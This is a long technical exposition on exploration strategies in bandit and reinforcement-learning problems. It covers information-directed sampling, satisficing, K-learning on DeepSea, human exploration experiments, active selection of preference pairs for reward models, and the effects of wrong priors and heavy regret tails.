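Russo and Van Roy's *information-directed sampling* measures how much an agent can expect to learn from a trial. In each round, the agent calculates every action's expected regret and its *information gain*, the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best. It then picks the policy that minimises the information ratio, the square of expected regret divided by expected information gain. The same ratio is also used to bound the regret of Thompson sampling.

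Some policy that mixes at most two actions always achieves the minimum, so the agent can find it by checking every pair.

For arms A and B in the wide case, A has an expected regret of 0.115 and teaches nothing. B has an expected regret of 0.315, and one trial is expected to lower the entropy by 0.064. If the agent takes B with probability q, the ratio is

(0.115 + 0.2q)² / (0.064q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2q = 0.115, so q is 58 per cent. In the narrow case, q is 0.4 per cent. The squared-regret policy that Qu and colleagues derived gives the same probabilities.

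The information gain of 0.064 does not affect the answer. When only one arm is informative, the agent tries it equally often however much each trial reveals, so it would also try a noisier B 58 per cent of the time. Noise matters only when the agent can choose between sources of information. With A, B and the noisy arm D all available, information-directed sampling chooses B with certainty in the first round.

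The method also works in the other cases. When the agent sees B's results in every round, both arms have the same information gain, so the agent minimises expected regret and takes A. If the standard deviation of the other 99 is 0.5, the agent immediately plays the arm that reveals them. If it is 0.1, the agent plays that arm with a probability of about a quarter per round. With the 1,024 ingredients, it tests half of the remaining candidates each time. Its information ratio in the first round is 1.44, compared with 129 for Thompson sampling.

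For any given beliefs, information-directed sampling has a ratio no higher than that of Thompson sampling, so every bound on Thompson sampling's Bayes regret that is derived from a limit on this ratio also applies to information-directed sampling. With K actions, the ratio is at most K/2. If the agent sees the results of all actions in every round, the limit falls to 1/2. For a thousand equally promising actions and 10,000 rounds, this lowers the regret bound from about 5,900 to 186. The bounds do not prove that information-directed sampling has lower regret than Thompson sampling on every problem, since the two agents will soon hold different beliefs.

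### Simulations and computing time

Information gain is often hard to calculate, so Russo and Van Roy also propose a version that replaces it with the part of an arm's posterior variance that is explained by which action is best. In the wide case, arm B is worth 1.33 on average if it is the better arm and 0.52 if it is not, and this difference accounts for 60 per cent of its posterior variance. In the narrow case, the share is 13 per cent. The rest of the variance is uncertainty about B's value that would remain even if the agent knew which arm was better. The measure does not include reward noise, so it would not distinguish B from D.

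The table gives average regret in three of their simulations, mostly over 2,000 runs. The problems with ten arms lasted 1,000 rounds.

| Method | Ten arms, success or failure | Ten arms, normal rewards | 30 arms described by five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling, variance version | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
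| Knowledge gradient for batches of trials | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

On the success-or-failure problem, the exact version scored 18.0, so the approximation barely affected the result. The improvement over Thompson sampling is notable because Thompson sampling is known to do well on ordinary problems like these, where the arms are equally noisy. The knowledge gradient for batches had an advantage because it was given the number of rounds.

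Information-directed sampling does worse in its bad runs than its average regret suggests. With normal rewards, its worst 5 per cent of runs had a regret above 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling and 117 for Bayes-UCB. The method also doesn't adjust for the time left, so it still experiments in the last round. It is slow as well. With 70 success-or-failure arms, the exact version took 0.19 seconds per decision, compared with 28 millionths of a second for Thompson sampling.

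### Which information should count

Russo and Van Roy object to making an agent value information about everything it is unsure of, rather than only about which action is best, because it would then give up reward to learn facts it can't use. In their example, a shop may show a customer any selection from n products. The customer picks a favourite from the selection, and the shop earns 1 if that is their first choice overall, 1/2 if it is their second, 1/3 if their third, and so on. Showing everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn about which selection to show. But if it maximised reward plus 0.2 times the information gained about the customer's full ranking, then with 1,000 products it would first show everything, then leave out the favourite to discover the second choice, then leave out both, and continue like this for about 850 rounds.

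Information about everything is usually easier to compute, though. Kirschner and Krause measure it as

ln(1 + posterior variance / noise variance)

which is 0.223 for a trial of B and 0.0025 for a trial of D. Their agent needs no prior. In place of the expected regret, it uses the highest upper confidence bound of any action minus the lower confidence bound of the action in question. In their simulations with unequal noise, some versions of the method beat UCB and Thompson sampling, and they remained competitive when the noise was equal.

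Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, use a similar measure in soft actor-critic. They keep the floor on policy entropy and add a second floor, on information gain. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and uses their disagreement as the posterior variance in the formula above. No fixed floor on information gain would suit every task, so the policy's expected information gain must be at least as high as that of a slowly updated copy of itself.

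Over five runs per task, this agent matched or beat ordinary soft actor-critic and four other exploration methods on standard movement tasks. Its advantage was clearest when large actions carried a penalty, which can leave an agent stuck doing nothing. On one such task, swinging up a pendulum, it covered the possible positions and speeds much faster than soft actor-critic did. The extra networks require more computation, and they reward the agent for learning about any part of its surroundings, useful or not. Even so, a floor on information gain addresses ignorance more directly than a floor on entropy, because an agent may learn nothing from random actions.

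There is also disagreement about which entropy to use. Shannon entropy, the measure used so far, comes from the theory of communication, and there is no obvious reason why it should suit maximizing reward. *Tsallis entropy*, here a version based on the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, gives a bound of √(2KT) instead of √(½KT ln K), which is lower once there are 55 or more arms. Devraj and colleagues ran information-directed sampling with both measures on their problem with one slightly better arm, using 40 to 100 arms. Although the bounds for 100 arms and two million rounds differ by about 1,500, the regrets were the same within the margin of error, and both were lower than that of Thompson sampling.

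### Settling for an action that is good enough

None of these measures helps an agent that faces thousands of nearly equal arms, because they are all defined by the best arm. Satisficing Thompson sampling, mentioned earlier as a remedy when time is short, changes the target. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) analyzes noiseless arms with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the number of arms grows without limit. Thompson sampling then never plays the same arm twice, because some untried arm is always better than those it has tried. Its average regret is 1/2 per round, which gives a total discounted regret of 1/(2(1 − γ)) with discount factor γ.

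An agent that keeps the first arm within ε of the top does much better. It needs about 1/ε trials to find one, which adds at most 1/(2ε) to its regret. After that it loses ε/2 per round on average, or at most ε/(2(1 − γ)) in total. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when ε = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1/√(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the agent should accept any arm above 0.9, which limits its regret to 10 instead of 50. With γ at 0.9999, the limit is 100 instead of 5,000.

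When rewards are noisy, the agent can't be sure that an arm is good enough, so it samples. In each round, it

1. draws a value from the posterior of every arm it has already tried,
2. plays the earliest-tried arm whose draw is within ε of the highest possible value, and
3. tries a new arm if no draw is high enough.

It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the first satisfactory one. Identifying the best of a million arms takes 13.8 nats of information, but identifying the first arm within 0.05 of the best takes about 4, however many arms there are. In the case of the two nearly equal arms, the same change of target keeps the agent on arm A. With ε at 0.05, A is satisfactory unless B is worth more than 1.05, which is five posterior standard deviations above B's estimated value.

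The regret bound has one term for each side of the compromise:

discounted regret ≤ (average shortfall of the target)/(1 − γ) + √(information ratio × information needed to identify the target / (1 − γ²))

Russo and Van Roy connect the choice of target to *rate-distortion theory*, which studies the fewest bits needed to describe something to within a given error. Here the question is how little the agent must learn in order to choose an action within a given distance of the best.

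One simulation had 400 actions and only 50 rounds. Each action's reward was the sum of the effects of two known features and an effect of its own. Satisficing Thompson sampling averaged a reward of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling and 0.79 for a satisficing agent that ignored the features. So the agent benefited both from settling early and from using one action's result to judge others.

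The user has to choose the tolerance ε, and the right choice depends on how much time is left. The theory is also incomplete. For noisy arms with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proven bound on regret grows like T^(2/3), but in simulations with ε = 3/√T, regret appears to grow like √T.

### When the width of the posterior is enough

Cohen and Treetanthiploet's learning premium helps identify when variance is a good guide to an experiment's worth. The premium is a sum over all the arms that a trial informs the agent about, and an arm adds more to the sum if the trial is expected to reduce that arm's variance more.

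If the arms are independent and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it plays, the sum has only that arm's term. The expected fall in variance is s⁴/(s² + v), where v is the noise variance. If v is the same for every arm, a wider posterior means a larger fall. The problem must also last long enough for the agent to use what it learns.

The remaining condition concerns the gaps between the estimates, which affect how likely a trial is to change the agent's choice. When s is 0.5 and B's estimate is 0.8, which is 0.4 posterior standard deviations below A's value, perfect information about B is worth 0.115 per round. When s is 0.1 and B's estimate is 0.96, the gap is again 0.4 standard deviations, and the information is worth 0.023, a fifth as much. The value of information is proportional to the posterior standard deviation when the gap is a fixed multiple of it. If B's estimate stays at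 0.8, the same fall in s cuts the value by a factor of 135.

A website that compares a few unrelated page designs over many thousands of visits comes close to meeting all four conditions, until one design is clearly ahead. A recommendation system whose items share features does not, because showing one item also provides information about the others.

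## Whether exploration needs randomness

A floor on policy entropy makes sense only if an agent's exploration comes from randomness, but optimistic agents explore heavily with an entropy of zero. In principle, an agent facing a fixed problem never needs to randomise. Given the agent's beliefs, each action has an expected total reward, which includes the later benefit of whatever the agent learns from it. Choosing at random gives a weighted average of these expected totals, which can't exceed the largest of them, so always taking the action with the largest total is at least as good.

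The argument assumes perfect planning, which is rarely possible. An agent usually has to approximate it, and randomness may be a way to do so that takes little computation. The hardest test is a problem in which the agent finds a reward only after a long run of correct actions.

### A reward at the end of a chain

*DeepSea* is a standard problem of this kind. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid. At each step it drops one row and moves either left or right. The only positive reward, worth 1 on average, is in the bottom right corner, and the agent gets there only by moving right every time. Moving right also gives a small negative reward on average, while moving left gives zero reward, so until the agent has reached the corner, all its evidence favours going left.

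Suppose the reward is N correct moves away and the agent tosses a coin for each move. Its chance of success in one attempt is

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ᴺ

An agent that chooses between left and right by flipping a coin has about a one in a thousand chance of moving right ten times in a row, and about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of doing so fifty times. Epsilon-greedy can do even worse. With ε at 0.1, an agent that has learned that moving right carries a small penalty moves right only 5 per cent of the time. Its chance of moving right seven times in a row is about one in 1.3 billion, compared with one in 128 for the coin-flipping agent.

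An agent can solve the problem without randomness by recording the moves it has tried. In a grid of 50 rows, the agent can reach 1,275 cells and has two moves in each, so there are 2,550 moves to try. If the agent plans every attempt to include at least one untried move, it will reach the corner within 2,550 attempts.

Random choices can also work if the agent makes them at the right time, as Thompson sampling did in the earlier chain of positions. Over ten moves, an agent that tosses a coin every time uses 6.93 nats of randomness and succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that tosses one coin at the start, to choose between "always left" and "always right", uses 0.69 nats and succeeds half the time. An entropy floor applies to each move separately, so it encourages a toss at every move.

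The entropy floor remains a problem after the agent has found the reward. A policy that takes the correct move 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.199, but over 50 moves it reaches the corner in 8 per cent of attempts.

### Passing uncertainty back along the chain

At the start of the grid, the agent may have made both moves hundreds of times and learned their immediate rewards. But it still doesn't know the reward 50 steps later, so an exploration rule has to account for that uncertainty when choosing the first move.

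Rewards already travel backwards in this way. The *Bellman equation*, the basis of most reinforcement learning, states that

value of an action = expected reward now + average value of the next action

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a similar equation for variance:

uncertainty of an action = local uncertainty + average uncertainty of the next action

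Local uncertainty covers the agent's doubt about an action's immediate reward and about where the action leads. The agent can work backwards from the last step to calculate a figure for every action. This figure is provably never less than the posterior variance of the action's value, provided that the agent can't return to the same situation within an attempt and that average rewards lie within known limits.

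It matters that the equation adds variances, not standard deviations. Suppose an agent chooses between a single reward with a noise variance of 1 and a chain of ten rewards with a noise variance of 0.1 each. After 100 trials of each option, the single reward has a posterior variance of 0.01. Each reward in the chain has a posterior variance of 0.001, and the ten variances add up to 0.01, so both options have a posterior standard deviation of 0.1.

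Many optimistic methods instead give each step its own bonus, proportional to its standard deviation. Here the bonus is 0.032 per step, or 0.32 for the whole chain, which is √10 times too large. The agent would need to try the chain 1,000 times before the chain's bonus fell to the level that the single reward's bonus reaches after 100 trials. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this choice 500 times, with the single reward worth 1 and the chain worth 0 in total. The agent that added variances soon settled on the single reward, while the one that added standard deviations had much higher regret.

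The equation averages over the actions the agent expects to take next, which limits how much uncertainty about a later reward counts towards earlier moves. Suppose that only the reward at the end of ten correct moves is unknown, with a variance of 1. If the agent expects to make every later move correctly, the first move also has an uncertainty of 1. If it expects to choose each of the nine later moves by a coin toss, the uncertainty halves at each one, leaving only 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, at the first move. Expecting to act randomly later can therefore hide the benefit of exploring now.

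K-learning, the method with a softmax policy and an uncertainty bonus, avoids this halving. It passes back a soft maximum of the available options' values, which is never lower than the highest value, so a large bonus at the far end of the grid still attracts the agent from the start.

### Experiments on deep grids

In 2021, O'Donoghue compared K-learning with other methods on DeepSea, with five runs per method and at most 100,000 attempts. A grid counted as solved once the method had found the reward in at least a tenth of its attempts so far. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 failed on grids deeper than 6, and soft Q-learning with a temperature of 0.05 failed beyond 14. Thompson sampling and K-learning were the fastest. Several optimistic methods were slower, but they too solved much deeper grids than epsilon-greedy and soft Q-learning, which ignored uncertainty.

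On a grid of depth 50, K-learning had not yet found the reward after 300 attempts, but it already assigned a high value to the unexplored corner. It reached the corner soon afterwards, and by attempt 1,000 it was collecting the reward regularly. Soft Q-learning had not crossed half the grid by then. K-learning's uncertainty bonus probably explains the difference, because soft Q-learning also chooses actions by softmax but has no term that favors places it has never visited.

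Three optimistic methods that used uncertainty were hardly better than epsilon-greedy and soft Q-learning, so O'Donoghue left them out of the main comparison. One of them was UCRL2, which O'Donoghue and colleagues had given as their example of a method that adds up standard deviations.

These agents stored a separate estimate for every cell, which is impossible in large problems. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) adapted K-learning to neural networks. Ten networks predict the reward, and the agent measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It adjusts its policy and its temperature together, in small steps. The table combines the results of both papers.

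| Method | Year of test | Uses uncertainty? | Deepest grid solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2021 | No | 6 |
| Soft Q-learning | 2021 | No | 14 |
| Actor-critic (neural network) | 2023 | No | about 14 |
| Actor-critic with a standard-deviation bonus | 2023 | Yes | about 50 |
| Bootstrapped DQN, an approximation to Thompson sampling | 2023 | Yes | about 50 |
| Neural version of K-learning | 2023 | Yes | at least 100 |

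All six methods choose with some randomness, so randomness can't explain the differences between them. The plain actor-critic also had the same reward-prediction task as the neural version of K-learning, so the difference between those two can't be explained by the extra task improving the network. With a limit of a million attempts, the neural version of K-learning reached the reward at depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs. The number of attempts it needed grew roughly with the square of the depth, as does the number of cells.

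In Ma and Lee's 2025 experiments, a method with no deliberate randomness began to outperform Thompson sampling as a similar grid grew. Together, the tests suggest that an agent needs to carry uncertainty across steps to solve deep problems, but can then choose its actions with or without randomness.

DeepSea exaggerates the difference, though, because it is designed so that random moves fail, while many tasks give some reward along the way. O'Donoghue acknowledges that some of the most impressive results in reinforcement learning came from simple random exploration, or from large amounts of human data. On 57 Atari games, the benefit of the new method was smaller but still substantial. It needed about 1.8 times fewer frames of play to reach the best median score of a comparable actor-critic agent. In an earlier test on the same games, O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced the epsilon-greedy choices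 of DQN, a game-playing agent, with random draws scaled by the uncertainty of each action. The agent improved on 51 of the 57 games.

### How people explore

People seem to use both directed and random exploration. Wilson and co-authors (2014) separated the two in an experiment with 31 students, who each played 320 short games. Each game had two options, which gave points that varied around fixed averages with a standard deviation of 8. The first four choices were forced, so that players saw either two results from each option or one from one and three from the other. They then had either one free choice or six.

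In an ordinary bandit, people mostly see results from the options they like, so it is hard to tell seeking information from seeking reward. The forced choices matter because they fixed how much information people had before their first free choice.

With six choices ahead, players were more likely to pick the option they had seen only once. They were equally likely to pick either option when that single result was 8 points below the other option's average. Their choices also followed the difference in averages less closely, as if they had added more noise to their estimates. Of the 30 players analysed, 25 had a larger bonus for information when they had six choices, and 28 had more decision noise.

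This result does not fit a rule in which uncertainty alone sets the amount of randomness. After the same four forced choices, a player is as uncertain about the action values with one choice left as with six. Thompson sampling would therefore make the first free choice with the same probabilities in both cases, and so would a policy with a variance-based entropy floor. Information is more valuable when players have more time to use it, which justifies the players' greater exploration in the longer games but not the increased randomness that produced part of it.

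Gershman (2018) tested more directly whether uncertainty affects people's choices as a bonus or as noise. The two have different effects on the chance of choosing option 1 over option 2. With posterior means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, an optimistic agent compares

m₁ + bonus × s₁ with m₂ + bonus × s₂

so what matters is *relative uncertainty*, s₁ − s₂. If option 1 is the more uncertain, the agent is more willing to choose it at every difference in means. Under Thompson sampling,

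chance of option 1 = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

so what matters is *total uncertainty*, the square root in the formula. It makes the agent respond less sharply to a difference in means. For example, if the means are 1.0 and 0.8, the agent takes the better-looking option 92 per cent of the time when both standard deviations are 0.1, but 61 per cent of the time when both are 0.5. A bonus would have no effect here, because both options would get the same one.

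Gershman found both effects in two experiments, and a model that combined a bonus with sampling fitted the choices best. Tomov and colleagues used the same contrast in their brain-imaging study, where the second effect was weak.

Choices that look random may be partly deterministic. An experimenter measures decision noise as whatever a model of the person's choices fails to predict, so a consistent habit that the model leaves out also counts as noise. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) examines how much of this noise is truly random. It also notes that random exploration can perform almost optimally if people implement it correctly.

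Even if people randomise, that doesn't mean they should. The optimal policy in Wilson's task has no decision noise and a smaller information bonus than the players showed. Randomness may help people compensate for a badly set bonus or avoid a calculation that is too hard. These reasons apply to people with limited time and memory, but they may not apply to an agent that can calculate a posterior variance exactly.

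More recent work also finds that people do not always seek uncertainty. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2026), 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On each turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing while exploring. After a random number of turns, they had to say which deck on each table had more cards of a particular colour, and they received $0.25 for each correct answer.

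Abir and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of an ideal observer's beliefs about the right answer, given the same cards. People usually chose the table they were more uncertain about. Uncertainty predicted their choices better than the amount of information they could expect from the next card, although expected information is the better guide to learning.

When people knew very little about either table, they instead chose the one they knew better. They switched when the total uncertainty of the two tables exceeded 1.28 nats, which is close to the maximum of 1.39 (2 × ln 2, because each table's answer has two possibilities). The switch affected about a fifth of choices. On those turns people gathered information more slowly but decided faster, and their final performance did not suffer. Abir and colleagues suggest that people do this to save mental effort.

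*On the computational principles underlying human exploration* (Fox, Dan and Loewenstein, 2023) tested people on a version of the chain problem. Participants explored a maze of rooms, without rewards, to learn how the rooms were connected. The starting room, which each participant passed through 20 times, had one door to a room with many further doors and another to a room with few. Someone who only counted how often they had used each door would choose the two equally often, while someone who looked ahead would favour the side with more left to explore.

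| Further doors on each side | Participants | Share of choices for the side with more doors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 161 | 50.7% |
| 5 and 2 | 120 | 54.9% |
| 6 and 1 | 137 | 57.2% |

In the two less balanced mazes, people did prefer the larger side, but only slightly. They would have had to choose it 86 per cent of the time in the last maze to visit all the further doors equally often.

Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Fox and colleagues checked how often participants chose the same door twice in a row in the room with many doors. A systematic explorer would avoid repeating a door, while someone who chose at random from six would repeat one a sixth of the time. More than half the participants repeated doors at least that often, and this group showed no significant preference for either side in the starting room. The others chose the larger side 61 per cent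 of the time in the last maze. In a second experiment, their preference weakened when the extra doors were further away.

Their preference also rose over the first few visits and then fell, though not all the way to an even split. An agent that explores to reduce uncertainty should lose its preference as it learns, whereas one that values variety for its own sake should keep it. The fall therefore supports the view that people explored to reduce uncertainty, though the remaining preference suggests that some may also have had another goal.

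### Choosing which answers to show a rater

Developers often improve language models by showing people two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. They use the answers to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like a response. Human judgements take time and money, so choosing informative pairs is useful. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of choosing them.

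For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses, from which the agent had to pick two. The four methods were

- passive exploration, which takes two responses as the model happens to generate them,
- softmax on the predictions of a single reward model,
- *infomax*, which takes the pair on whose ranking ten reward models disagree most, and
- *double Thompson sampling*, which picks one of the ten reward models at random, takes its favourite response, and repeats this until it has two different responses.

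A larger model, trained on human preferences, simulated the human raters. The agents updated their reward models after every 32 answers. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and calculated how often the simulated rater would prefer that pick to an ordinary response. They averaged the results over five runs.

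Double Thompson sampling learned fastest, needing only about 3,000 answers to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Softmax was the best of the tested methods that don't measure uncertainty, but it was well behind. It worked best at low temperatures, so more randomness would not have closed the gap. Infomax did very well early on and then fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting feedback on responses already known to be poor.

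For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5 per cent of the time. At some points during training, both softmax and double Thompson sampling ranked the worse response higher. The ten reward models still disagreed enough for double Thompson sampling to keep testing both responses, and it eventually corrected the mistake. Softmax did not track uncertainty in its estimates, and after 40,000 answers it still favoured the worse response.

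One approach also uses ten networks while the other uses one, but this doesn't seem to make its predictions of single preferences more accurate. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 40,000 answers and found them about equally good at that task. The ten networks were much better at predicting pairs of preferences jointly, which tests how well a model represents its uncertainty.

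Both softmax and double Thompson sampling make random choices, so this experiment supports using uncertainty to direct exploration but does not show that randomness is necessary. The raters were simulated, and the reward models were small networks on top of a fixed language model, so the tenfold saving may differ with human raters or with a language model that is also trained.

### What randomness does provide

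Randomness still has uses that an uncertainty bonus does not automatically cover. It spreads out an agent's choices when the agent must make many before seeing any results, as in the website example, although an agent that keeps track of pending trials can do this without randomising. Randomness is also essential against an opponent who could otherwise predict the next move. The argument about averages fails in that case because the opponent's reply depends on the policy, so a mixture can earn more than any single choice.

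A random policy can also be easier to learn. Under K-learning, action probabilities change gradually as the estimates change. With a deterministic rule, a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can make the agent take a very different path. O'Donoghue makes a similar point about Thompson sampling, where the plan can change greatly between attempts because each one uses a new random draw. A neural network that learns in small steps can follow a slowly changing policy more easily, which was one reason for adapting K-learning to neural networks. This advantage is computational, since a perfect planner would not benefit.

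The most general use of randomness is to keep an agent from permanently abandoning a good action after bad luck, even if its posterior is wrong. An optimistic agent's growing exploration bonus gives similar protection, but only if the agent measures its uncertainty reasonably well.

The protection weakens as the sequence of actions the agent must explore gets longer. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that random noise in an agent's choices ensures that it eventually explores everything it can reach, but that it may take exponentially long to learn the best policy. With two arms and ε at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent returns to an abandoned arm about once every 20 rounds. If the abandoned option is instead a sequence of ten moves, and the agent now avoids each of them, it completes the sequence about once in 10 trillion attempts.

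## Whether the estimate of uncertainty can be trusted

Thompson sampling, optimism and a variance-based entropy floor all rely on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty. An agent that starts with too high an estimate makes unnecessary trials, but their results bring the estimate down. If the estimate starts too low, the agent skips the trials that would reveal the mistake.

Suppose arm B's value comes from a distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, but the agent believes the standard deviation is 0.1. B is then the better arm 34 per cent of the time, while the agent puts the chance at 2.3 per cent. As in the narrow case, an agent that follows the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.99 never tries B, and nor does an optimistic agent that uses the 97.5 per cent quantile. Both see only arm A's rewards, so their estimates of B never change.

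A Thompson sampling agent does try B, about once every 44 rounds at first, but it learns little from each trial. If B is worth 1.3 and its rewards stay close to that average, an agent with the right s needs three trials, which take about eight rounds, before its estimate of B passes 1.0. The overconfident agent needs 67 trials because its prior carries as much weight as 100 rewards, and those trials take roughly 650 rounds. By then it has lost about 175 in reward, compared with about 1.4 for the other agent.

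### A wrong prior

The overconfident agent eventually recovers because its prior makes a value of 1.3 very unlikely but not impossible. O'Donoghue notes that, in general, if an algorithm's Bayes regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, it still does under a wrong prior, as long as that prior does not rule out anything that could be true.

The reason is simple when the agent's prior gives every possibility at least 1/c of its true probability. Regret on a given problem is never negative on average, so correcting the probabilities multiplies each problem's contribution by at most c:

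true Bayes regret ≤ c × (Bayes regret under the agent's prior)

However, the factor can be very large. In the example, the true density near 1.3 is about 33,000 times the density under the agent's prior, and the ratio is even larger further out.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves a different bound. Over H rounds, using the wrong prior changes Thompson sampling's expected reward by at most about H²ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can't lose more than H, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 1/H. For the two priors in the example, ε is 0.65.

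### Errors that return in every round

Data gradually outweigh a wrong prior. In complicated models, however, the agent usually draws from an approximate posterior, and it can repeat the same error in every round.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, simulated two arms worth 0.6 and 0.5. The agent's prior ranked them in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.5. Over 100 rounds, agents whose draws had 4.5 times or 0.3 times the correct spread both had higher regret than one that used the exact posterior. Once the agent with too little spread has learned that the worse arm is worth about 0.5, it tries the better one only 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent under the exact posterior. In most runs it would not try the better arm again within 100 rounds.

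They then prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if the error never exceeds a small constant. The proof uses one construction for draws that cause too much exploration and another for draws that cause too little.

A small error in the approximate posterior can cause too much exploration. Suppose the data have almost proved that A is better than B, but B still has the higher value in 1 per cent of the approximate draws. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the approximation is then only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, but the agent keeps choosing B in 1 per cent of rounds however much data it collects.

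In the case of too little exploration, the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, from the approximation to the posterior. Variational inference, a common approximation method, minimises this divergence, so its approximation can leave out real possibilities. If it leaves out every value of B above 1.0, the divergence is 0.42 in the wide case and 0.023 in the narrow one. The agent then never chooses B, so its posterior for B never changes, and the same approximation has the same error at every later step.

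Phan and colleagues show that a little forced exploration solves the second problem. In round t, the agent picks an arm at random with probability p_t, which falls to zero slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. The exact posterior then settles on the best arm, so the approximation must too. If B is better and the posterior chance that A is best has fallen to one in a million, sampling from an approximation with a divergence of 0.42 picks A at most about 4 per cent of the time. Forced exploration cannot solve the first problem, because the posterior has already settled in that case.

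*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) finds that a version of Bayes-UCB can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds if the divergence is limited in both directions. It also notes that the constructions in which approximate methods fail are worst cases, so these methods need not fail on average.

O'Donoghue and Lattimore's optimistic set roughly indicates how accurate the agent's choice probabilities need to be. The overconfident agent's probability of 2.3 per cent is far below the 15 per cent the set requires in the wide case. Because the set shrinks as the posteriors narrow, an error that is harmless early can matter later.

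### Rare runs with very large losses

Even an agent with the right model and an exact posterior can be unlucky. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn study algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins limit. For normal rewards and many other continuous distributions, they prove that

chance that regret exceeds x ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a size proportional to the number of rounds T. The approximation is rough and concerns only the power of x. It means that a loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. Average regret can still grow like ln T, because each tenfold range of losses adds about the same amount to the average. But the average of squared regret, which matters to someone who wants to avoid large losses, grows at least almost in proportion to T.

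These losses start with bad luck on the best arm. Suppose B is worth 1.3, but its first few rewards average z, which is well below A's value of 1.0. With a noise variance of 1, an agent that explores as little as the limit allows will make only about n = 2 ln T/(1.0 − z)² trials of B in T rounds. The chance that n rewards average z or less is roughly exp(−n(1.3 − z)²/2). Putting the two together gives

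chance of staying with A ≈ T^(−r), where r = ((1.3 − z)/(1.0 − z))²

If z is −1, seven bad rewards are enough to keep the agent on A for most of a million rounds, and r is 1.32. As z falls further, r approaches 1. Bad luck on the best arm is much more dangerous than good luck on a worse one, because the agent would keep choosing a worse arm that looks too good only if its rewards stayed unusually high throughout the run, and the chance of that falls exponentially with T.

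The tail is lighter when rewards are successes or failures, because even the worst possible start, an unbroken run of failures, gives some evidence about which arm is better. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of a loss above x falls like x^(−1.36). Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to broader classes of rewards. They show that the property behind the 1/x tail fails for rewards within known limits and for rewards with a known bound on how extreme they can be on average, both commonly studied classes.

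The tail of the regret distribution gets heavier if the agent underestimates the noise. Fan and Glynn show that if the noise variance is k times what the agent assumes, the chance of regret above x falls only like x^(−1/k), and average regret grows roughly like T^(1−1/k). Average regret therefore grows roughly like T^0.75 if the noise has twice the assumed standard deviation (k = 4), and like T^0.96, almost linearly, if it has five times (k = 25). Fan and Glynn find the same for Thompson sampling with normal rewards.

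Rewards that depend on one another have a similar effect. A commuter who tries the bus during a week of roadworks may count five delays with one cause as five separate pieces of evidence. If half of each reward's deviation from the average carries over to the next reward, the average of many rewards has three times the variance that an agent assuming independence would expect. Regret then grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3).

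Fan and Glynn show that exploring more makes large losses rarer. If an optimistic agent acts as though the noise variance were 1 + b times its assumed value, the chance of a loss above x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Average regret still grows like ln T, but it is 1 + b times as large. They prove that no algorithm can get this protection with less average regret across all the problems it might face. For an arm B worth 0.8, doubling exploration (b = 1) raises regret over a million rounds from about 138 to 276, while the chance of spending most of the run on the wrong arm falls from on the order of one in a million to one in a trillion. Doubling also keeps regret logarithmic if the true noise variance is up to twice the assumed one.

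### Inflated variance in linear bandits

Underestimating uncertainty can hurt more when actions share features. The earlier website advertisements are an example of a *linear bandit*, where each action's average reward depends on d known features with unknown weights. If its prior and noise model are right, Thompson sampling has a Bayes regret that grows like d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. But to prove a bound that holds for every fixed problem, researchers had to multiply the standard deviation of the posterior the agent samples from by about √d.

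*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that the agent can fail without this inflation. In the paper's examples, the agent assumes the wrong noise variance or prior variance. It tries two features once each and then chooses between them, which slightly biases its estimates. Across d pairs of features, these small biases add up.

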